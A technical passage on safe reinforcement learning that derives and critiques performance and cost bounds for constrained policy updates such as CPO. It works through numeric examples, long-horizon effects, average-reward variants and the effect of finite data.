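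Eshwar and colleagues prove that, for any closed class of functions, the estimates never decrease and remain lower bounds on the Q-values of the current policy, as long as the initial estimate meets the condition. When the class contains every function, the method is the same as ordinary policy iteration. The guarantee differs from the one in conservative policy iteration because only the lower bound on the return is guaranteed not to fall from round to round. The return itself can fall as long as it stays above that bound.

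How tight the lower bound is depends on the class of functions the learner can represent. If the learner for the machine can represent only constants, a constant c meets the condition only if r + 0.9c ≥ c for every reward r. The reward in F is 0, so c can be at most 0. A learner that starts with an estimate of 0 therefore keeps it forever, and its lower bound on a return of about 10 is 0. Eshwar and colleagues also bound the distance between the final policy and the best one, by 2/(1−γ) times the largest gap between the two sides of the consistency condition under the final estimate. For the constant estimate that gap is 2, the reward for "fast", so the bound is 40, while a reward of 2 at every step would give a return of only 20.

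For neural networks, the method turns the conditions into penalties in the training objective, and the theorem no longer applies. In experiments on inventory control and two standard control tasks (cart-pole and inverted pendulum), the estimates consistently stayed below the true values, and the method performed as well as or better than the baselines.

Eshwar and colleagues argue that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state and action. The objection applies to TRPO's theorem, whose penalty includes a maximum over all states and actions. It is too strong for Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, which estimates a single average, the target's policy advantage, and uses the largest reward R wherever it needs a worst-state value. That algorithm doesn't need accurate values everywhere because it takes very small steps, such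 as the increase of 0.0005 in the probability of "fast".

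## An upper bound on cost after an update

The reward bound carries over to cost with one change of sign. The derivation is otherwise the same, but to see how far the cost could rise, we add the largest possible error to the surrogate instead of subtracting it. With

ε_C = maxₛ |Āc(s)|,

the result is Corollary 2 of Achiam and colleagues:

J_C(π') − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) [ Āc(s) + (2γε_C/(1−γ)) · TV(s) ].

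A problem with several costs has one such inequality for each, with its own ε_C. Given exact advantages, they all hold at once.

Because ε_C uses an absolute value, a state where the new policy has a much lower cost than the old one raises the penalty as much as a state where its cost is higher by the same amount. The absolute value is necessary because the surrogate weights the cost reduction in a state by how often the old policy visited it. If the new policy visits that state less often, the reduction is smaller than predicted.

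For the machine, raising the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a penalty of 180 × 0.0431 × 0.0957 = 0.742. Adding this to the surrogate estimate of the rise in cost, 0.412, gives an upper bound of 1.154, about three times the actual rise of 0.395.

### The update with both guarantees

A user can build both bounds into the choice of the next policy. Write D for the average KL divergence between the two policies over the old policy's states. The fully guaranteed update picks the π' that solves

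maximise 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) Ā(s) − a√D

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) Āc(s) + b√D ≤ d.

Achiam and colleagues specify only "appropriate coefficients". Replacing the average TV distance with √(D/2) in Corollaries 1 and 2 gives a = √2·γε/(1−γ)² and b = √2·γε_C/(1−γ)². The constraint applies to the upper bound on the new policy's cost return, which is stricter than applying it to the surrogate's prediction.

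If the old policy is feasible, this problem always has a solution. At π' = π the surrogate and the divergence are both zero, so the left side of the constraint equals J_C(π), which is at most d, and the old policy is therefore a candidate. The return cannot fall, for the same reason as when we maximised the reward bound alone. By Corollary 2 the new policy's true cost return is at most d, so the next update also starts from a feasible policy. By induction, if the first policy is feasible, every later policy meets the limit and the return never falls.

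These guarantees require small steps. Achiam and colleagues describe the penalties as steep for discount factors close to 1, and at γ = 0.99 the coefficients a and b are about 14,000 times ε and ε_C, respectively. Even at γ = 0.9, the machine's policy changes slowly. With a cost limit of 0.95 and the tighter TV distance in place of √(D/2), the update raises the probability of "fast" only from 0.1 to 0.128. The certified upper bound on cost is then 0.602, still below the limit, so the reward penalty is what stops the update.

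Replacing ε and ε_C with constants that cover every candidate policy would make the coefficients easier to compute, but for γ above one half the update then returns the old policy, as it did with the reward bound alone. The upper bound on the new policy's cost return is also never below the old policy's cost return, even when the new policy's cost return is clearly lower.

### The update without the penalties

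Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) drops both penalties and adds a trust region of size δ:

maximise Σₛ ρ(s) Ā(s)

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) Āc(s) ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

The constraint now applies to the surrogate's prediction of the new cost return, which can be too low. Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues bounds the resulting violation. (The algorithm they run solves this problem only approximately, whereas the proposition concerns the exact solution.) Its proof takes three lines:

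J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) Āc(s) + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · √(D/2)

≤ d + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · √(δ/2)

= d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)².

The first line is Corollary 2 in KL form. The second uses both constraints of the update, which require the first two terms to add up to at most d and D to be at most δ. The third collects the constants.

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess over the limit is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400, times ε_C. If every step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted costs can sum to at most 100, so the bound is vacuous once ε_C passes 0.071 for a limit near zero, or 0.064 for a limit of 10. An ε_C of 0.071 is small. It means that in some state, possibly one that neither policy ever reaches, the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by as much as a 7% chance of one extra unit would. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with the same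 δ, γ = 0.995 and limits between 0.1 and 10. With those settings, the excess is about 5,600 times ε_C, and costs between 0 and 1 can sum to at most 200, so the bound is vacuous above about 0.036.

Shrinking the trust region tightens the guarantee slowly, because the excess falls only with the square root of δ. With ε_C = 0.1, capping the excess at 1 requires a δ near 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy updated within that limit differs from the old one in about one decision in 2,000 on average. This calculation assumes a value for ε_C, but the trust region does not limit ε_C in states that the old policy never visits.

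The user could also keep δ and lower the limit inside the optimisation by the permitted excess, so that the true cost return stays below d. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the lowered limit is negative once ε_C exceeds about 0.007, and no policy can meet it if costs are non-negative.

A result from another algorithm shows how little of the worst case the cost constraint removes. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split each update into two steps. The first computes action probabilities that meet the cost limit, and the second fits a neural network to them, with a KL limit but no cost constraint. For a feasible old policy, they prove that the new cost return is at most

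d + ε_C/(1−γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)².

The middle term is the most that the surrogate can add when it is unconstrained. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term raises the permitted excess from 1,400 to 1,500 times ε_C. Constraining the surrogate therefore reduces the permitted excess by only a fifteenth, because nearly all of it comes from the possible shift in states. The constraint matters much more at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, where the permitted excess is about 10 times ε_C with the constraint and 110 times ε_C without it.

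*ProSh* (2025), which proposes a method that restricts the agent's actions directly, criticises bounds of this type because they are local, depend heavily on the size of the trust region and do not formally guarantee that an update is safe. The last two criticisms are correct. The first is true only in practice, because Corollary 2 holds for any two policies but is usually too loose to be useful unless they are close. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that the bound loosens without limit as γ approaches 1 with δ fixed, and that it omits any error in estimating the advantages and costs.

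Tangri and Calliess also extend the guarantee from the average cost to the cost of individual runs, by constraining the probability that a run's cost exceeds d. They enforce this constraint with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability by σ²/(σ² + (d−μ)²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a run's cost. Keeping this bound at or below 2% requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below d. Since the variance depends on the expected squared cost, they write that expectation as a discounted sum too, so that the same surrogate and worst-case argument apply to it. The resulting bound on the violation contains the factor √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)² from Proposition 2, and at the 2% level the term for the squared cost is also multiplied by 49.

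### A violation that passes the surrogate test

A two-step episode without discounting shows how an actual excess can arise, as opposed to the worst case in the proof. In the first step the agent either enters a room or stays outside, and in the second it acts either safely or riskily. It incurs a cost of 1 only if it acts riskily in the room. Under the old policy, the agent enters with probability 0.1 and, once inside, acts riskily with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 0.01. The new policy raises both probabilities to 0.3, and the cost limit is 0.05.

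The surrogate adds two separate effects to the old cost of 0.01. Entering the room more often, while behaving as before inside it, adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Acting more riskily inside, while entering as often as before, adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The predicted cost is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05, exactly the limit, so the update passes. The true cost is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, 80% above the limit.

Multiplying out the true cost shows what is missing:

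(0.1 + 0.2) × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04.

The last term is the extra visits times the extra risk per visit. The surrogate leaves it out because it evaluates each change as if the other had not happened, so it underestimates the cost of making both. In the notation used earlier, this term is the remainder Σₛ [ρ'(s) − ρ(s)] Āc(s). The probability of being in the room at the second step rises by 0.2, and the new policy's expected cost advantage there is also 0.2.

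With the penalty included, the update fails the test. At the second step, the probability of being in the room rises by 0.2 and the probability of being outside falls by 0.2, so the absolute changes add up to 0.4. Multiplying this by the largest expected cost advantage, 0.2, gives a penalty of 0.08 and a ceiling of 0.13. The half-range refinement of Metelli and colleagues halves the penalty, which lowers the ceiling to exactly the true cost, 0.09. The bound is informative here because a shift in states can add cost in only one step.

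A small trust region would have excluded this update, whose average KL divergence over the two steps is 0.085. With δ = 0.01, the largest equal increase raises both probabilities to about 0.16. The surrogate then predicts a cost of 0.022, while the true cost is 0.026. The product that the surrogate omits is much smaller than before, but the new policy would still exceed a cost limit of 0.022 by about a sixth.

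In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples, and they attribute its overshoot in practice partly to noisy estimates of the cost advantages. Noise can cause overshoot, but the update in the room example violates the limit even with exact probabilities and advantages. More data would not remove this violation, because the error comes from the surrogate. Only a smaller step, a penalty or a margin below the limit would help.

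### A safe update that the bound rules out

The opposite mistake, rejecting a safe update, can occur in the machine example. Suppose the cost limit is 0.95 and the proposed update again raises the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2. The true cost return after the update is 0.826 and the surrogate estimate is 0.843, so the update is safe and passes the surrogate test. But the certified ceiling is 0.431 + 0.412 + 0.742 = 1.584, so a user who accepts only certified updates has to reject it. The half-range penalty lowers the ceiling to 1.214, which is still above the limit, although the same refinement was enough to certify the improvement in return.

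The table compares the three figures for this update and a few others that start from the old policy. The last row is for the variant in which the machine can also wait in the failed state, at a cost of 1 per step.

| New policy | True cost return | Surrogate's prediction | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" 0.16 | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.945 |
| "Fast" 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.843 | 1.584 |
| "Fast" 0.23 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 2.220 |
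| "Fast" 0.25 | 1.011 | 1.049 | 2.718 |
| "Fast" 0.2, waits half the time in F | 1.406 | 1.028 | 10.114 |

With a limit of 0.95, the machine could safely go fast with a probability of up to 0.233. The surrogate test stops at 0.226 and the certified test at 0.160, so the certified test allows a bit under half of the safe increase. It allows a larger share when there is less room below the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the probability could safely rise to 0.117, and the certified test allows a rise to 0.1135, about 80% of the safe increase. The penalty grows with the square of the step, so it matters less when the limit keeps the step small. This comparison assumes that the user knows the true ε_C of every candidate.

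The last row shows why a user might still prefer the certified test. If the limit were 1.1, the policy that waits would pass the surrogate test and then exceed the limit by 28%. The certified test rejects this policy, but the ceiling of 10.114 is uninformative because costs between 0 and 1 can sum to at most 10 at γ = 0.9. A user who saw only that ceiling could not tell whether the update was dangerous or the bound was loose.

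Proposition 2 is looser than the ceilings in the table. If δ is just large enough to allow the update to 0.2, its bound on the cost return is 0.95 + 1.130 = 2.080. Part of the gap between 2.080 and 1.584 comes from using KL divergence instead of TV distance, and the rest from assuming that the surrogate's prediction reaches the limit. Proposition 2 applies to any CPO update before it is computed, but once the optimiser has proposed a particular policy, Corollary 2 with the computed surrogate gives a better ceiling.

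### The two guarantees together

If the old policy is feasible, Propositions 1 and 2 both apply to the exact CPO update. The return falls by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)², and the cost return exceeds d by at most the same expression with ε_C in place of ε. A user with a tolerance for the fall in return and another for the excess cost can compute the δ that meets each and use the smaller one. Halving either tolerance divides the corresponding δ by four.

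Over many updates, permitted losses in reward can add up because each reward bound starts from the old policy's return. Ten updates could each lose the full amount. The cost bound always starts from d, so the permitted excess does not accumulate as long as each update finds a policy that meets the surrogate constraint.

Milosevic and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for their trust region method, with 1/(1−γ) in place of 1/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) disappears because they multiply returns by 1−γ. Their formulas agree with those above if ε and ε_C are computed from unscaled advantages. However, the paper also defines its advantages with the factor 1−γ, so the denominator should be (1−γ)².

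Another pair of bounds avoids worst-state advantages. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) bounds the reward loss by half the step-size limit times the largest second derivative of the return on the straight line between the old and new network parameters. Its bound on the cost excess has the same form, with the cost return in place of the return. The curvature along that line, however, is no easier to know before the update than ε_C. The theorem explicitly requires a feasible old policy for the reward bound but not for the cost bound. The same distinction applies to CPO.

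### When the old policy already breaks the limit

The proof of Proposition 2 does not use J_C(π) ≤ d. It needs only a new policy that meets the surrogate constraint, so the cost guarantee still holds when the old policy is infeasible, provided the trust region contains a policy that meets that constraint. The reward guarantee no longer holds in this case, because its proof requires the old policy, whose surrogate value is zero, to be a candidate. An infeasible old policy is not a candidate, so the best remaining policy may have a negative surrogate value.

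Suppose the limit for the machine is 0.3, below the old cost return of 0.431, and δ = 0.01. CPO then has to lower the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.068. The true cost return falls to 0.298, and the return falls by 0.162. A weaker reward bound is still available by the reasoning that gave Liu and colleagues their extra term. The surrogate cannot be lower than −ε/(1−γ), so the loss is at most

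ε/(1−γ) + √(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)²,

which is 0.379 for this update.

If the limit is 0.2, no policy in the trust region meets the surrogate constraint. Achiam and colleagues then ignore reward for one update and only reduce cost. For this case Tangri and Calliess prove that

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)².

The trust region contains the old policy, so the lowest predicted cost there is at most J_C(π), and the bound adds the penalty to that prediction. The machine's recovery step lowers the probability of "fast" to about 0.06 and the true cost return to 0.261, but the inequality guarantees only that the cost return is at most 0.652. Using the surrogate's actual prediction lowers the bound to 0.486, which is still above the starting cost. Only the TV form of Corollary 2, with a bound of 0.385, guarantees that the recovery step reduces cost.

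The fully guaranteed update can also start from an infeasible policy, but only if the violation is small. For the machine, the TV form can certify a cost reduction of at most 0.057 from the old policy. With a limit of 0.4, the update lowers the probability of "fast" to 0.091 and reduces the return by 0.045. With a limit below 0.373, the problem has no solution. Methods that first improve reward and then project the policy back onto the feasible set need a separate analysis when the old policy is infeasible, because the policy must move some distance to reach that set however small the first step was. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore treats feasible and infeasible old policies separately when it bounds the divergence after the projection.

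When the limit is zero, any policy with some risk is infeasible, and recovery can become the normal kind of update. *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses this case by requiring each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, so the rest of the step can improve reward. Setting β = 1 makes it behave like CPO. In the machine, the largest predicted reduction at δ = 0.01 is 0.166, so β = 0.5 would require a reduction of 0.083.

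The bound for a recovery step also starts from the previous policy's cost return rather than the fixed cost limit used in Proposition 2, so the permitted excess can grow from one recovery step to the next. Recovery steps may be needed even when the initial policy is feasible, because a violation as large as Proposition 2 permits can leave no policy in the next trust region that meets the surrogate constraint.

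## How the guarantee weakens over long horizons

The penalties in the reward and cost bounds both contain 1/(1−γ)², so they grow with the square of the effective horizon, while the return grows only in proportion to it. Over a long enough horizon, the penalty exceeds the largest loss in return the update could cause. The table shows this for the machine and the usual update, which raises the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2. The last row uses the discount factor from Achiam and colleagues' experiments.

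| γ | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ)² | Old return | Actual change | Change certified by Corollary 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10.5 | +0.48 | −0.40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 104.8 | +4.38 | −86.2 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 40,000 | 209.6 | +8.71 | −353.9 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound still allows the machine to lose 82% of its return. At γ = 0.995, the bound is vacuous because it allows a loss at least as large as the machine's whole return of 209.6, and the return cannot fall below zero when rewards are never negative.

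### Where the two factors come from

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the performance difference identity. It is a matter of units, and multiplying every return by 1−γ removes it.

The other factor comes from the shift in states, because the proof of Corollary 1 treats each change in the next state as if it persisted in full through all later steps.

A rough count gives the same penalty. Over the effective horizon, the two policies choose different actions roughly TV/(1−γ) times. Each disagreement can change every later state, and those later steps have a total weight of γ/(1−γ). At each later step, the surrogate can be wrong by up to 2ε. Multiplying these gives 2γε · TV/(1−γ)².

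The term ε can contribute a third factor of 1/(1−γ), because an advantage is itself a sum over future steps and can be that large when costs lie between 0 and 1. For the machine, ε stays near 0.05 at all three discount factors, because a repair takes one step and no single action has a lasting effect.

Kakade and Langford's guarantee for the final policy of conservative policy iteration also has a factor of 1/(1−γ)², but for a different reason. If no target has a policy advantage above A, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most A/(1−γ)² times a mismatch ratio. To get this ratio, divide the share of discounted time the optimal policy spends in each state by the probability of restarting there, and take the largest result. One factor of 1/(1−γ) again comes from the identity. The other arises because the data may cover a state thinly, since restarting in s with probability μ(s)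 guarantees only that a share (1−γ)μ(s) of the discounted time is spent there.

### What "tight" means

Papers call these bounds tight in very different senses. Achiam and colleagues use the word in a weak sense that concerns only the case π' = π, so a penalty a thousand times larger would still qualify. Kakade and Langford's bound is exact in the two-state problem described earlier, but exactness in one problem doesn't make a bound accurate in ordinary ones. In the machine example, the penalty in Corollary 1 grows from 44 times the surrogate's actual error at γ = 0.9 to 440 times at 0.99 and 880 times at 0.995. Kakade and Langford's bound also covers only mixtures, so its exactness doesn't establish that a bound for any two policies needs the squared horizon, but another two-state problem does.

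### A rare change that cannot be undone

Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent starts in a safe state. The old policy always stays there. At each step, the new policy has a 0.001 probability of moving, at no immediate cost, to a second state from which it cannot return. In that state, the old policy would incur no cost, while the new one incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

The surrogate predicts no added cost. Leaving has a cost advantage of zero because the old policy would incur no cost afterwards, and the surrogate gives no weight to costs in the second state because the old policy never visits it. The new policy spends 9.0% of its discounted time there, so its cost return is 9.0. The average TV distance over the old policy's states is 0.001 and ε_C is 1, so Corollary 2 gives a ceiling of 19.8 on the new policy's cost return.

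That ceiling is only 2.2 times the true cost return, and most of the gap comes from using the largest absolute value in ε_C. The new policy's expected cost advantage is 0 in one state and 1 in the other, so the half-range refinement of Metelli and colleagues halves the penalty to 9.9. This matches the rough count of 0.1 departures over the effective horizon, each adding 99 units of later cost. The true cost return is lower because a run can leave only once, which matters less as departures become rarer. With a leaving probability of 0.0001, the true cost return is 0.980 and the half-range ceiling is 0.990. Therefore, no bound built from ε_C and the average TV distance could use a smaller power of the effective horizon and still hold in every problem.

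The example uses TV because the KL divergence, with the new policy as its first argument, is infinite if the old policy never leaves the first state. A KL trust region would exclude this update, but it can allow it if the old policy occasionally takes the same actions. Suppose the old policy leaves with probability 0.0001 and, once in the second state, incurs a cost half the time. The average KL divergence is then 0.008, which is inside a trust region of δ = 0.01. The surrogate predicts that the cost return will rise from 0.49 to 5.35, but the actual value is 9.01. With a cost limit of 5.5, the new policy would satisfy both of CPO's constraints, but its actual cost return would exceed the limit by 64%.

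### How long a changed action matters

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for a failed machine that is working again one step later and for the agent in the last example, which never recovers. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) replaces this factor with an *ergodicity coefficient*, which measures how long a difference in the starting state lasts under the new policy.

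The coefficient m measures how much the starting state can affect where the new policy spends its time. For each pair of starting states, it is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences in the expected discounted number of steps spent there, and m is the largest such value over all pairs. After the update, a run of the machine that starts in S spends 9.17 discounted steps in S and 0.83 in F, while a run that starts in F spends 8.26 in S and 1.74 in F. Both differences are 0.917, so m = 0.917. If the runs from two starting states had no state in common, m would be 1/(1−γ), its largest possible value.

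The replacement is valid because probabilities add up to one. A changed action that makes one next state more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, so whatever the two futures share cancels out. The original proof ignores this cancellation. Dai and Gluzman derive their result by treating ρ as the long-run distribution of a process that restarts with probability 1−γ at each step, the construction behind Google's PageRank. They then apply known results on how long-run distributions respond to changes in transition probabilities. On unscaled returns, their bound is

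J(π') − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) [ Ā(s) − 2γεm · TV(s) ],

and the upper bound on cost adds the penalty instead.

With two states, m = 1/(1−γλ), where λ is one minus the sum of the two probabilities of switching state. The difference between two runs is multiplied by λ at each step, and m is the discounted sum of what remains. For the machine, λ is 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1, and for the agent that cannot get back, it is 0.999. The table compares the resulting ceilings on cost with those from Corollary 2.

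| New policy | 1/(1−γ) | m | True cost return | Ceiling from Corollary 2 | Ceiling with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, "fast" 0.2 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.826 | 1.584 | 0.911 |
| Machine, "fast" 0.2, waits half the time in F | 10 | 1.56 | 1.406 | 10.114 | 2.448 |
| Agent that cannot get back | 100 | 91 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 |

The machine's update now passes a cost limit of 0.95. The certified change in return rises from −0.403 to +0.420, compared with a true gain of 0.483. Under the same limit, the certified test now accepts policies that choose "fast" with probability up to 0.207, compared with 0.160 before. The highest probability that is truly safe is 0.233. A longer horizon weakens the guarantee only a little. At γ = 0.995, the certified gain is 7.47 and the true gain is 8.71. For the policy that waits, the upper bound on cost return is now well below the largest possible value of 10,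 so it gives the user some idea of how bad the update could be.

The coefficient hardly helps for the agent that cannot get back, and it shouldn't, because the damage really does last. The new ceiling is exactly twice the true cost return, and the half-range refinement would bring it down to the true value. Dai and Gluzman assume that every policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts, but the old policy in this example does not. For γ below 1, however, the equation for ρ' − ρ in the proof of Corollary 1 gives their bound without that assumption.

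Dai and Gluzman also show that m is the smallest constant that can be computed from the new policy's transitions alone and still hold for every old policy. But nobody has run the new policy, and calculating m exactly requires its full transition matrix. A user who has that matrix and the rewards can calculate the new return directly. Swapping the two policies in the formula makes m describe the old policy, but the TV distance is then averaged over the new policy's states.

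An upper limit on m is enough, though, and knowledge of the system sometimes provides one. If every repair takes exactly one step, λ cannot be positive, so m is at most 1 for every policy. The cost ceiling for the machine's update is then 0.917, still below 0.95. In Point-Gather, a task used by Achiam and colleagues, a run lasts 15 steps, so a changed action can affect at most 15 steps, while the factor 1/(1−γ) corresponds to 200.

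For larger systems, Dai and Gluzman prove a general limit. Suppose that, from any state, the probability of being in state y exactly ℓ steps later is at least q times the probability of starting in y. Then

m ≤ 2ℓ / (1 − γ + γ^ℓ q),

which stays finite as γ approaches 1 if ℓ and q are fixed. These numbers must hold for the actions that the new policy favours, which the old data may hardly cover.

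Dai and Gluzman conclude that their results justify discount factors such as 0.99 and 0.995, which the earlier bounds could not support. This justification holds for systems that recover quickly under the new policy, but it does not help with a robot arm that might damage itself, because the damage would be lasting.

### Averages over an unlimited run

Discounting also gives little weight to late costs. At γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps from now counts less than 1% as much as a failure now. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue in *ACPO* that limits on discounted cost favour policies that are safe only in the short term, and they instead limit the long-run average cost per step.

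The performance difference identity is simpler in the average-reward setting. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) proves that the difference in average reward is Σₛ ρ'(s) Ā(s), where ρ' is the new policy's long-run share of time in each state and the advantages are computed from reward minus the old policy's average. This identity has no factor of 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the discounted bound in Corollary 1 by 1−γ removes its first such factor, but the second remains and makes the bound fall to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even though the true difference in returns, rescaled the same way, converges. In the machine example, the rescaled bounds are −0.04, −0.86 and −1.77 at the three discount factors, while the true gain settles near 0.043.

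Zhang and Ross replace the second factor with κ−1, where κ is *Kemeny's constant*. This is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. If J now stands for average reward per step, their lemmas give

J(π') − J(π) ≥ Σₛ ρ(s) [ Ā(s) − 2(κ−1)ε · TV(s) ].

For the updated machine, κ is 1.909. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.037 per step, and the true gain is 0.043. Zhang and Ross use the largest κ of any policy, although their proof needs only the new policy's κ. Their theorem also replaces ε with the average absolute advantage. That average does not shrink to zero as the policies approach each other, so maximising the bound could leave the policy unchanged, as in Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration.

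Kemeny's constant κ grows with the number of states n, because κ−1 is at least (n−1)/2 however fast the effect of the starting state dies out. Consider a process with 1,000 states that draws each next state from the same distribution, whatever the current state. The starting state stops mattering after one step, so m = 1, but κ−1 = 999. The bound on the shift in states is then vacuous once the policies disagree in one decision in 999. Dai and Gluzman's bound also has an average-reward version with m in place of κ−1, and they show that it is tighter than the version with κ−1.

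The average-reward bounds stay finite because their assumptions exclude irreversible mistakes of the kind described above. The main theorem of Zhang and Ross requires every policy to be able to reach any state from any other. A second version, with a different constant, allows states that a policy leaves for good, but each policy must still settle into the same set of states wherever it starts. The machine meets only the weaker condition, since a policy that is always careful never visits F.

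The agent that cannot get back meets neither condition. Its average cost jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as its probability of leaving is above zero, because every run eventually leaves and incurs cost at every step afterward. No penalty proportional to the policy change can bound this increase.

Agnihotri and colleagues apply the average-reward theory to problems with cost limits. Their update has the same form as CPO's, and their bounds have the same form as Zhang and Ross's, but with a smaller number σ in place of κ−1. σ is the largest value of 1/√(1−λ) over all policies and all eigenvalues λ of each policy's transition matrix other than 1. With two states and λ = 0.9, σ is 3.16 while κ−1 is 10. The bound, which they describe as tighter, depends on a false lemma.

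A two-state problem shows the error. Action A switches to the other state with probability 0.05, and action B does so with probability 0.95. The new policy always picks A. The old policy also picks A, except in state 1, where it picks B 1% of the time. The TV distance between the long-run state distributions is 0.0413, which is 9.0 times the average TV distance between the policies. The lemma's bound is only 3.16 times that average.

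If A has cost 1 in state 1 and all other costs are 0, the upper bound on the new policy's average cost is 0.4989, but the true average is 0.5, so the bound is false. The proof mistakenly bounds one term by an average of square roots, whereas Zhang and Ross show that this term is exactly κ−1. Agnihotri's 2025 thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents the average-reward bound as a central contribution.

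The algorithm never computes σ, so the experiments do not depend on the lemma. Agnihotri and colleagues report an average reward 41% above CPO's on one simulated robot task, while staying within the cost limit. They also report more violations on two larger tasks. When the old policy is infeasible, their worst-case theorem adds the squared violation to δ. That part of the theorem relies on second-order approximations, so it would not be a strict guarantee even with a correct lemma.

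If the old policy is feasible, replacing σ with m makes the guarantee valid. The exact update then exceeds the limit on average cost by at most √(2δ) · mε_C. With m = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, this bound is 0.14ε_C. On the same per-step scale, the bound in Proposition 2 is 14ε_C at γ = 0.999, the discount factor that Agnihotri and colleagues used for CPO.

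## What finite data does to the guarantee

The bounds so far use exact values for the old policy's cost return, its advantages, the average divergence and the worst-state advantage ε. A user with only a record of the old policy's runs has to estimate the first three, and for states missing from the record nothing in it determines ε. Each estimate needs a margin for error, and the guarantee then holds only with probability 1−φ, where φ is the failure probability. (Most papers call it δ, which is the size of the trust region here.)

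### What the record can supply

The old cost return is the easiest quantity to estimate, because it is the average of the runs' discounted costs. *Hoeffding's inequality* needs only independent runs and a known range. For the true mean to be at most t above the sample mean with probability 1−φ, it is enough to have

n = range² / (2t²) · ln(1/φ)

runs. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the range is 100. A margin of 1 at 95% confidence then takes 5,000 × 3.00, or about 15,000 runs. Stopping each run after 500 steps leaves out a cost of at most 0.66, so this is about 7.5 million steps just to find out how costly the current policy is.

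Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra runs. If 100 successive updates must all be covered with 95% probability, each can have a failure probability of 0.0005, which raises the requirement to 38,000 runs per update. Collecting separate runs for each new policy adds more to the total than the higher confidence level does.

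Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the runs' costs vary. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) also considers an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that uses the sample variance. If the runs' costs have a standard deviation of 5, this inequality reduces the number of runs needed from 15,000 to about 1,360. It still requires the range of possible costs, and with only a few runs its margin is wider than Hoeffding's.

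The surrogate is also an average, but it is noisier relative to its size. For the machine's usual update, each recorded choice of "fast" contributes 7.75 to the estimated cost change and each "careful" contributes −0.38. The mean is 0.412 and the standard deviation is 2.39, so 1,000 independent states give a standard error of 0.076. States from the same run are correlated, so the same number of them gives a larger standard error.

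The two policies determine the exact divergence in any recorded state, so only the average over states has sampling error. However, the penalty multiplies that error by a large coefficient. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the average TV distance changes the penalty by 198ε.

The worst-state advantage is a maximum, and a sample can miss the state where it occurs. A state where the old policy spends 0.1% of its time has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent samples, and a state it never visits is always absent. Without data, the only general limit comes from the range of possible values. If costs lie between 0 and 1, |Āc(s)| is at most TV(s)/(1−γ). For the machine this gives ε_C ≤ 1, although the true value is 0.043. The penalty rises from 0.742 to 17.2, a vacuous value because no cost return can exceed 10.

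### Errors in the learned values

A neural network usually estimates the advantages, and its errors don't necessarily shrink with more data. In Achiam's bound, if the learned values in state s are off by up to c(s), the factor in front of TV(s) grows by 2c(s). An error that is the same for every action cancels, so only errors in the differences between actions' values matter.

The term can still be large. When γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 1 in the learned values is 1% of their range. That error adds 19 to the penalty for the machine's usual update, whose true gain is only 4.38.

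Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put this error into a guarantee for learning from a fixed record. Their update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its estimated advantage and then rescales, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. The new policy can therefore reach only states that the policy behind the data could reach. In this notation, their bound has the form

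J(π') − J(π) ≥ G − 2α/(1−γ) · [ γε/(1−γ) + F ].

G is non-negative and grows with the average KL divergence of the update, α limits the TV distance in every state, and F bounds the average error of the learned values. An average is enough for F because the update cannot change any action's probability by more than a factor of e^α. The bound still depends on the worst-state ε.

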